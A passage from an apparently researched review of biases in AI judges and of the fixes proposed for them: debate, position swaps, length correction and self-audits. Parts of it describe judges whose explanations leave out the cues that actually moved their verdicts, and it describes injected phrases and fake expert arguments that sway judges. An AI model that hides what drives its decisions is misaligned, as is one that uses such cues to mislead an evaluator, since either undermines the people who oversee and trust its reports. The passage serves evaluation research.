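| gpt-oss-120b, judge gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the small differences in the last two could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

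Where debate helped, it mainly made the judges less lenient. They accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Ahmed and colleagues found the same leniency in models that checked feedback on students' programs. A proposer that argues alone makes judges more lenient, because they get only reasons to accept. A critic can give the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Opus 4.5, however, was too strict when it saw only the solution, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more correct solutions.

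Elasky and colleagues attribute the failures in both pairings to two missing conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working from the solution alone. Once a critic was present, the judge also largely stopped checking and instead summarised what the two sides had said. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was only 0.7 points better than the judge, which is within the noise.

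Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairings can't establish a general rule. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Extra computing is a less likely explanation, at least for programming, where Elasky and colleagues report that adding a second consultant did not close the gap.

The rebuttals didn't measurably improve the judge's performance. In the three successful pairings, the judge did just as well when it saw only the opening statements, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts were the same as after the full debate. One independent criticism was enough, so these results support outside auditors at least as much as debate. The critic could come from the same developer as the proposer, or even be the same model, but it had to be better than the judge.

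The experiment tests correctness and does not include cues such as length or order. A judge can check an objection to a program by working through the code, but it has no comparable way to check a critic's complaint that an essay is padded. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers run a trial on their own tasks before relying on debate, to see whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. To test for shortcuts, such a trial would have to measure accuracy when a cue is present.

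## The view that the test should be built to block shortcuts

Self-audits, outside audits and debates all end with a judge deciding whether a criticism is fair, and the judge can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised an invented citation in its critique but still found no bias in its verdict. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the test so that the shortcut can't affect the result, whatever the judge thinks of it.

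Position bias shows the appeal of building the test to block shortcuts. In a self-audit, the critic has to guess from a single verdict whether the order of the responses mattered. A program can instead swap the responses, ask the judge again and compare the two verdicts. This works without knowing why the judge chose as it did. The program applies the same rule to every pair, and anyone with a log of the verdicts can check that it did. A critique is harder to check because someone else has to judge whether it is right.

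### Position swap

Zheng and colleagues described the usual version in 2023:

1. The judge compares responses X and Y, with X shown first.
2. In a separate call, the judge compares them again, with Y shown first.
3. A program converts the second verdict back to the original labels, so that a vote for the first response counts as a vote for Y.
4. If both verdicts name the same response, that response wins. If they differ, the result is a tie.

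Suppose a judge favors whichever response comes first. When X and Y are about equally good, it picks X when X is first and Y when Y is first, so the program declares a tie. The judge is still just as biased, but its bias no longer makes either response win. When X is clearly better, the judge picks it in both orders, and X wins.

The swap doubles the number of judgments and only deals with order. A judge that always picks the longer text will choose a padded response in both positions, so it passes the check with a perfect consistency rate. Testing every order also takes many more judgments as responses are added, because three can appear in six orders and four in 24.

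### Length-controlled win rates

A program can't swap the lengths of two responses as it can their positions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, instead estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract that effect. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois and colleagues correct the score after the judge has finished, by fitting a logistic regression to its verdicts:

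P(m wins on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

Here m is the model, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The difference θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of Δ across all instructions, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so an enormous answer counts for little more than a long one. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently.

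To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for every instruction, and average the results. Suppose on one instruction θ_m − θ_b is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the last term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the regression predicts a win with probability σ(−0.2 + 0.61) = σ(0.41) = 0.60. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.2) = 0.45, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

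Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be more concise or more verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

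The regression uses the length of the answers, not their content. If longer answers win because they are more complete, φ will include part of that advantage, and the correction will remove that part. This is a real risk because all five of Soumik's judges could recognise a more complete answer. The method also corrects only an average, not individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a judge to choose between two drafts.

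A similar calculation can correct for leniency. Ahmed and colleagues fitted a regression to five human-labelled sets of feedback on students' programs, which reduced the largest error to 1.2%. Their method needs human labels, while length control needs only the verdicts and a word count.

### Hiding the author and the formatting

To stop a judge from favouring a famous model or its own name, a program can delete model names from the prompt, give the responses neutral labels in random order, and remove sentences in which a model identifies itself. But neutral labels reduced self-evaluation bias by only about a quarter in Visa's study of merchant risk, and earlier research found that models can recognise their own text.

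*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference on pairs of answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer from such pairs and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its answers.

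More capable models often had a stronger self-preference, so switching to a better judge isn't a reliable fix. Having the judges compare the answers on one dimension at a time reduced self-preference, but only by 31.5% on average. Measuring self-preference relies on two AI judges to decide which answers are equal. On pairs chosen to be difficult, their decisions matched those of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

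To reduce formatting bias, Soumik recommends either putting all responses in the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The instruction is a bias warning and relies on the judge to follow it. Converting the responses avoids that reliance, although Soumik did not test this method. Conversion can also remove useful formatting, such as the layout of a table or a block of code, which makes an answer harder to read. The judge would then be comparing texts that no user will see.

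### Fixed criteria

An instruction to pick "the better response" leaves the judge to define "better", and its definition may change from one pair to the next. With fixed criteria, the developer defines "better" before seeing any responses. The judge scores each response on each criterion, and a program combines the scores using weights chosen in advance. Extra length then helps a response only if it raises one of the scores.

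Developers often let the judge choose the winner as well. Soumik's judges scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, but they named the winner separately, and their choice didn't have to match the scores. Some judges' verdicts don't follow their scores. For one judge in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), the scores on the criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts.

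Having a program add up the scores solves that problem but not the halo effect, in which one attractive quality raises the scores for everything else. If neat headings lead a judge to score accuracy too high, the total will include that error. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each criterion its own prompt, though this requires more model calls.

Separate prompts also prevent a problem that Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In one example, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old. The response says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long set of rules that included it.

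Every model tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Clearer rules helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Using one criterion per prompt also prevents the order of criteria from influencing the scores.

Simple criteria may be enough for many tasks. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), who released the judge-testing tool *Judge Reliability Harness* through the think tank RAND, cite recent studies in which a simple grader with a rubric matched or outperformed more complex methods.

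### Training on both orders

A developer who can retrain the judge may not need to swap the responses every time. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made the swap part of the training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

1. The judge receives a pair of responses in both orders. The researchers know which response is better.
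2. For each order, the judge reasons in writing and gives a verdict.
3. The judge earns the consistency reward only if it picks the better response both times.

As a formula, the reward is:

R = 1[y_XY = r] × 1[y_YX = r]

Here y_XY and y_YX are the verdicts in the two orders and r is the better response. Each bracket is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that always picks the first response is right in one order and wrong in the other, so R is always 0.

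The reward requires correct verdicts because a judge could be perfectly consistent just by always choosing the longer response. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) warns more broadly against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. A model may agree with itself, or with other models, because of a shared bias or a preference for one answer position.

Training needs pairs with a known winner and access to the judge's weights, which users of most commercial models do not have. The consistency reward also targets only the effect of order, but developers can train for other kinds of consistency. Liao and colleagues found that further training made a judge more consistent between checking one rule and checking many.

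### Soumik's comparison of corrections

Soumik tested several of these methods on the same judges. The table shows the share of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which each judge's verdict matched the human verdict. The combined method puts both criteria and stepwise reasoning in a single prompt and runs it in both orders.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Position swap | Criteria | Stepwise reasoning | Combined |
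|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.652 | 0.695 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.660 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.655 |

The combined method raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains for Claude and Flash remained statistically significant after Soumik adjusted for the number of comparisons, but Llama's did not. With the combined method, Flash slightly outperformed Claude at about one-fifteenth of the cost per verdict.

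The two largest gains seem to have different causes. More than half of Flash's gain appeared with the position swap alone, which supports the case for blocking shortcuts. Claude gained less than one point from the swap alone but about seven from stepwise reasoning. Reasoning also cut Claude's ties from 98 to 14, so Claude may have improved mainly because it picked a winner more often. Its gain is therefore weak evidence for blocking shortcuts.

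The combined method also did not make the judges generally less biased. On the pairs with a padded answer, four of the five judges moved towards the longer text. GPT-4o's verbosity score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell, from +0.40 to +0.32. With fifty pairs, the smaller changes could be due to chance. Claude's preference for markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73 with the combined method but dropped to +0.49 with stepwise reasoning alone.

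Soumik did not test self-audits or debate, so the comparison can't show whether these corrections work better or worse than asking judges to reflect or argue.

### How forced ties can lower accuracy

The results were quite different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Position swap | Stepwise reasoning | Combined |
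|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.800 | 0.785 | 0.830 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.665 | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o | 0.734 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.835 | 0.765 |

The position swap alone lowered all five scores. The drops of 6.5 to 11.1 points for Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were statistically significant. These three judges also did worse with the combined method.

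The scoring explains much of this. Soumik counts a tie as wrong when the answer key names a winner, and LLMBar always names one. Imagine that a judge compares 100 such pairs in both orders, without calling any ties itself:

- It is right in both orders on 62 pairs.
- It is right only in the first order on 11 pairs.
- It is right only in the second order on 10 pairs.
- It is wrong in both orders on 17 pairs.

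The judge gets 62 + 11 = 73 pairs right when asked once, in the first order. With the swap, the 21 pairs on which its two verdicts differ become ties, which all count as wrong, so its accuracy falls to 62%. The swap can't correct a wrong verdict, because a pair that was wrong in the first order becomes a tie at best. On MT-Bench, a forced tie was sometimes correct, because people had called a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs.

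A developer can use the swap to find doubtful verdicts and have a person decide those pairs. If the developer sets aside the 21 disputed pairs in this example, the judge is right on 62 of the remaining 79, or 78%. This is a poor choice when every pair needs a winner and nobody is available to settle the disputed ones.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing AI judges that Google set out in October 2026. Developers first give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests the scoring criteria are too vague. They then compare the judge's verdicts with human experts' verdicts, using a statistic that corrects for chance. Finally, they have separate evaluators score one criterion each, such as factual accuracy or tone, and run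 at least two different models on the same output.

The method relies on measurement and never asks a judge to criticise its own verdict. Its parts detect different problems. Repeated runs reveal random variation but not bias, since a judge that always prefers the first response gives the same verdict each time. A comparison with experts can expose leniency. Disagreement between two models shows that at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both prefer markdown.

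Google's Chrome for Developers site gives more specific advice on prompts and targets. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises developers to give a judge detailed scoring guidelines and examples of passes and failures, and to have it write out its reasons before it assigns a label. *Build an expert judge* sets a target of at least 0.61 for Cohen's kappa. The best result in Soumik's study, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method, was 0.549 against human verdicts on MT-Bench. The 0.61 target may be hard to reach on open-ended questions, because people often disagree about the answers too.

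### Shortcuts that are hard to block

These methods only work on shortcuts that someone has already discovered. Swapping the order of each pair and correcting for length, for example, does not protect against an unnoticed preference for markdown. A program must also be able to find the misleading feature and neutralise it without changing what the response says. This is easy for order and model names, and possible for length if the developer only needs an average.

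Invented authority and misleading confidence don't meet that condition. Changing the order of the answers doesn't remove a false citation, and deleting every citation would also remove the real ones. A program could check whether a cited work exists, but an answer that relies on Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism would still pass, because the paper did appear in *The Lancet*.

Confidence is just as difficult to block as a shortcut. A second model could rewrite both answers in a neutral tone, but it might also remove doubt that the evidence supports. Criteria can reward accuracy, but the judge still needs the relevant facts, such as whether fingernails grow after death. Soumik did not test any of the corrections on either of these cues.

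In tests by Yin and colleagues, bias warnings helped with invented citations, but a warning also requires someone to know about the shortcut beforehand. The general self-audit doesn't require that knowledge, but it corrected few of those errors.

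## Whether a judge can tell what moved its verdict

In a self-audit, the judge has to explain why it chose as it did, which a position swap doesn't require. The explanation is useful only if something in the verdict or the judge's reasoning reveals the shortcut.

Telling what influenced a verdict involves three abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose the second of two answers is labeled as written by an expert, and the judge picks it.

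- **Recognising the cue** means that the judge can point to the label and knows that labels can mislead.
- **Attributing the verdict** means that it knows whether it would have picked the other answer without the label.
- **Deciding well once warned** means that it compares the answers on their content after somebody tells it to ignore labels.

A judge can recognise a cue and still be wrong about whether it influenced the verdict. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, identified citations as fake but wrongly called its verdicts unbiased. A judge can also decide well without explaining what influenced it. On the same pairs, the bias warning, which Claude read before reaching a verdict, helped it more than the self-audit did.

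### Explanations that leave out the cue

Researchers studying ordinary question answering were the first to find that models leave influences out of their explanations. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The models often followed the suggestion and wrote step-by-step explanations that never mentioned it. Those models are long out of date, but Chen and colleagues reported a similar result for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). These models often used hints in the prompt but rarely acknowledged them in their reasoning traces.

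Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, looked for the same omission in AI judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with explanations in simple language, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. People wrote all the texts. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The prompt gave the two texts, then one invented sentence about each. Each sentence attributed its text to a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, or gave its date as 2025 or 1950. The researchers then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else. On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. This shift of 30 percentage points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

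| Preferred label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert over unknown | +18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human over language model | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| Language model over unknown | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

With 100 pairs per test, shifts of three to seven points could be due to chance, but the larger shifts are hard to explain that way. The date may sometimes be fair evidence, because a scientific explanation from 1950 could be outdated. Preferring a story because a person supposedly wrote it is harder to defend.

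The judges never mentioned the label in their explanations, citing reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead. A critic who read only these explanations would have found no sign of the shortcut.

The experiment's prompt asked the judges for a verdict first and then a brief reason why the chosen text was better. The reason came too late to guide the choice, and the question didn't call for mentioning the label, since a label doesn't make a text better. The judges might have named the label if asked whether it mattered. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can omit a shortcut, but not that the judges were unable to report it.

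Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. This time, two judges often mentioned the date on ELI5, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, and its verdicts shifted by 30 points. On the stories, Gemma never mentioned the date either, but its verdicts still shifted by 31 points.

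Mentioning the cue therefore did not stop it from influencing these two judges. They may have treated a recent date as a good reason to prefer an answer. If so, their explanations were accurate, but their verdicts could still be manipulated.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for a judge's tendency to give plausible reasons that did not cause its ranking. It proposes testing the judge's behaviour instead of trusting its account. The researcher changes the cue but not the texts, then checks whether the ranking and the explanation change. A self-audit that starts from one verdict lacks this comparison.

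### Text that imitates careful thought

A reasoning trace gives a critic more to examine than a one-line reason. But a trace can also take in misleading text from the prompt, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*. Members of the same group had already swayed judges by inserting "wait, wait, wait" between two responses. They now tested 17 models, seven ordinary and ten reasoning models, with two kinds of text:

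- **Simple cues** are short phrases between the two answers, such as "Let me think" or an announcement of second thoughts. The wrong answer always comes second, just after the phrase.
- **Fake arguments** come after both answers and support the wrong one. One version claims that experts agree, another gives several steps of weak reasoning, and a third pretends to reconsider before settling on the wrong answer.

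The simple cues lowered accuracy the most on Truthy-DPO, a set of preference pairs about truthful answers. Average accuracy there fell from 65% to 56% for the ordinary models and from 63% to 57% for the reasoning models. On chemistry questions, it fell from 78% to 71% for the ordinary models and from 76% to 72% for the reasoning models.

In one published trace, DeepSeek-R1 noticed a fake argument and still followed it. The model was comparing two answers to a question about the best restaurant nearby. Answer A offered to search if the user gave a location, while answer B explained that an AI has no location. With no added text in the prompt, the model leaned towards B. When the prompt claimed that many experts preferred A, the model mentioned the experts and wrote that it still had to reason the question through. It then argued for A and ended by guessing why the experts liked it. A critic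 can find the claim about experts in this trace, but the arguments for A would also make sense if that claim had played no part.

Wang and colleagues then tried two prompts to counter the effect. The reflection prompt asks the judge to identify what is influencing its verdict. It tells the judge to pause and check whether surface features are influencing it, whether its reasoning is sound or takes shortcuts, and whether it has considered everything relevant, and to revise its approach if it finds a problem. The other prompt mostly tells the judge how to decide, using a list of rules such as checking that each step follows from the last and ignoring elaborate reasoning with no substance.

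The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three texts of each kind.

| Misleading text | Task | Models | No added prompt | Reflection | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cues | Preference pairs | Ordinary | 52.7 | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Simple cues | Preference pairs | Reasoning | 67.8 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| Simple cues | Chemistry | Ordinary | 68.2 | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| Simple cues | Chemistry | Reasoning | 78.4 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
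| Fake arguments | Preference pairs | Ordinary | 54.6 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| Fake arguments | Preference pairs | Reasoning | 51.9 | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| Fake arguments | Chemistry | Ordinary | 41.2 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Fake arguments | Chemistry | Reasoning | 57.2 | 60.4 | 62.3 |

Reflection made little difference to the ordinary models. Its largest benefit was for reasoning models on chemistry questions with simple cues, where it added about 7 points. With fake arguments, the reasoning models gained between 1.5 and just over 3 points.

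Wang and colleagues emphasise that reflection lowered reasoning models' accuracy on preference pairs by as much as eight points. That drop occurred with the phrase about second thoughts and came entirely from one model, o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.20. The average of the other nine models barely changed. On the same pairs, 14 of the 17 reflection scores for this phrase are identical to those for "Let me think". Separate runs with some randomness would rarely match so closely, so these results need checking before anyone concludes that reflection harms reasoning models.

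The rules did better than reflection in six of the eight rows, which suggests that a judge gains little from being asked to look for influences on its reasoning. The most important exception is the ordinary models' drop of more than five points on preference pairs with fake arguments. Wang and colleagues did not report how the two prompts affected questions without misleading text, so some of the chemistry gains may be unrelated to the cue.

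### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

A more direct test of attribution is to ask a model what would change its answer and then make the change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) does this with questions about mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. In one task, the model sees an original prompt and an edited one and predicts whether its answer would differ. In another, it names the part of a prompt that most affects its answer. The researchers run the model several times on each version to see how it actually answers.

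Raw accuracy can be misleading here. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that knows how often the model's answers change but never looks at the individual example:

skill = score − score of the simple rule

The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of +0.147 across nine tasks. If the simple rule already scores 0.80, a perfect model can have a skill of only +0.20, so Zeng and colleagues are too harsh in describing +0.147 as far from the maximum of +1. The result shows that models have some information about their own behaviour, but the individual failures show that this information is unreliable.

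In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a school mathematics problem correctly. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown both prompts, each model wrongly predicted that its answer would stay the same.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. It was asked how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other places two. The prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude did not follow that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five runs. When asked which part of the prompt had affected its answer most, it chose the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction changed none of the five answers, while removing the requirement to answer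 in hours changed all five.

In a self-audit, a critic that sees a suspicious label may blame it for a verdict the label did not affect. This error is as much of a problem as a missed cue. Yin and colleagues' prompt reduces the risk by telling the critic to answer "no" when in doubt, but the critic then misses more real biases.

Zeng and colleagues trained three open models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, then had the models predict each other's behaviour. Training improved their aggregate skill at prediction, but it may not have given them insight into their own workings. In one comparison, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. In another pairing, a model had an advantage in predicting itself, so the evidence is mixed. The successful predictions could come largely from general knowledge of how language models behave, which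 an outside auditor can also have.

### Whether a critic shares the judge's blind spots

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt self-audits. When a model reviews its own work, the same parameters (the numbers it learned in training) produce both the work and the review. Han and colleagues argue that the model therefore brings the same errors and blind spots to the review. They contrast this with people, whose monitoring of their own thinking is at least partly separate from the thinking itself.

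Supporters of outside auditors expect AI judges to have a "bias blind spot" because the same parameters produce both the verdict and the critique of it. But a model can respond very differently to a different prompt, so shared parameters don't guarantee shared mistakes. As a critic, Claude identified an invented citation that it had accepted as a judge.

Han and colleagues report no experiments, but they do make a prediction that researchers can test. Without outside information, self-correction should help only as far as the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a judge that compares two responses without ties, a simple calculation shows what this requires:

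change in accuracy = (1 − a)h − af

Here a is the judge's original accuracy, h is the share of its wrong verdicts that the audit overturns, and f is the share of its right verdicts that the audit overturns. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and the audit overturns half of its wrong verdicts. If the audit also overturns 10% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02. If it overturns 15% of them, accuracy falls by 0.02. The more accurate the judge, the larger h must be relative to f for the audit to raise accuracy.

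In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model did a task, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer, and the first model could then revise it. Self-review caught the most errors but did not significantly improve accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% of those from a reviewer in another model family.

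Self-review rejected 18 of the first model's correct answers. The model kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all to wrong answers, so self-review would have done more harm if the model had always followed it. A judge that can ignore its critic is protected from bad criticism in the same way, but it can also ignore criticism that would have corrected a mistake.

### How a self-audit could work without insight

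Supporters of self-audits can accept all this evidence and still defend the method. A judge that rereads two responses with a definition of the bias and room to reason may compare them better than it did the first time. It doesn't need to identify what caused its first verdict, just as a writer can fix a typo without remembering how it happened.

The experiments by Yin and colleagues fit this explanation well, because their critic never saw any reasons for the first verdict.

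However, a second look may not be enough by itself. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers with the first attempt in view. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, revising was no better than answering afresh for four of the models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models guessed the ratings, from 1 to 10, that reviewers had given in 908 film reviews, all five became less accurate when they revised. Claude's average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while human participants' fell from 2.43 to 2.00.

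Rating a review is closer to an AI judge's work than solving a mathematics problem is, so the result suggests that judges that score one response at a time may have the same problem. The five models are old, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for newer ones in the GPT-5 series.

They explain the failure by arguing that a model learns nothing new about the right answer from its own first attempt. That is plausible, but a judge often doesn't need new information, because both responses are already in the prompt and it may only have to compare them more carefully. Their revision prompt also gave no information beyond the question and the first answer, so they did not test whether a second look with better instructions would help. If repetition alone adds nothing, the gains that Yin and colleagues found probably came from the definition of the bias or from the written critique.

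A model may also miss its own errors because it can see the conversation that produced them. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model should review work in a new session, without that conversation. It cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) later analyzed Song's data and found little benefit from the new session. The F1 score for finding errors was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

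Song's reviewers still saw the work itself. For an AI judge, the corresponding test would be to hide the first verdict. A researcher could run three versions of the self-audit on the same pairs, with the same definition of the bias and the same number of calls:

1. In the ordinary version, the critic sees the judge's real verdict and examines it for bias.
2. In the hidden version, the critic sees only the two responses and explains how the bias could mislead a judge on this pair. The judge reads this and decides without seeing its first verdict.
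3. In the reversed version, the prompt falsely states that the judge chose the other response.

If the audit works by examining the first verdict, it should be more accurate when the judge can see that verdict than when it is hidden. If the audit works as a fresh look, accuracy should be about the same in both cases. Reversing the stated verdict would show whether the verdict itself has become a cue, because a judge that tends to keep whatever verdict it reads would then choose differently.

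A further check would measure attribution directly by running the judge on each pair with and without the misleading cue. Of the verdicts that are wrong with the cue, some would be right without it, so the cue probably caused those errors, and others would be wrong either way. A critic that can attribute verdicts to their causes should report bias more often in the first group, while one that only notices wrong answers would report it equally often in both.

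The critic could still succeed by guessing which cues tend to sway a judge. If a different model of similar ability critiques the same verdicts just as well, the judge has no special insight into its own choices. If the critic also does as well when the first verdict is hidden from it, a developer can skip that verdict and save a call to the model.

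## Whether debate corrects shortcuts or spreads them

Supporters of debate expect one judge to expose another's shortcut, but a judge may also give up a sound verdict when a critic objects, and judges with the same preference may reinforce it in one another. Most studies of debate measure agreement with people, which doesn't show whether debate reduces shortcuts, because a group can become more accurate overall while relying more on the length or order of the answers.

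### A judge and a critic over three rounds

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how debate affects shortcuts, using the exchange between judge and critic from the tinned tomatoes example. Both models score the two responses from 1 to 10. After three rounds, the response the judge scored higher wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

The researchers ran each debate on the original pair of responses and again after one change, which both the judge and the critic could see, then compared the two verdicts. They swapped the order of the responses, lengthened one, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked the models to reason about the task before judging. The tests used 480 pairs from MT-Bench and 439 from the user-preference data in CALM, with nine combinations of judge and critic drawn from four models. Newer models have since replaced all four.

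The table shows the consistency rate on MT-Bench after a change of order for six of the nine combinations. R1-Qwen-32B is a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Judge | Critic | No debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3.3-70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
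| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

Consistency fell after the first round of debate in all 72 combinations of model, change and dataset, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Two more rounds did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias and that this happens in the first round.

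### Stronger shortcuts or unstable verdicts

The consistency rate can fall without the shortcut getting stronger. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree with the judge, so the debates may have overturned verdicts more or less at random. A judge that changes its verdict in one debate but not the other becomes inconsistent, even if the order of the responses didn't cause the change.

A simple calculation shows how much random changes could explain. Suppose there are no ties and a debate reverses each verdict with probability p, whatever the order or length of the responses. The consistency rate then becomes:

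CR_after = CR − 2p(1 − p)(2CR − 1)

If each verdict flips independently with probability p, a pair switches between consistent and inconsistent with probability 2p(1 − p), because exactly one of its two verdicts must flip. DeepSeek-V3's consistency rate was 0.821 before debate. If debate flipped 9% of its verdicts at random, the rate would fall to 0.821 − 0.164 × 0.642 = 0.716. The measured rate was 0.715.

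The next table applies the same 9% to the average starting rates across all nine combinations and both datasets, and gives the falls in percentage points.

| Change | Average rate before debate | Measured fall | Fall expected from random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
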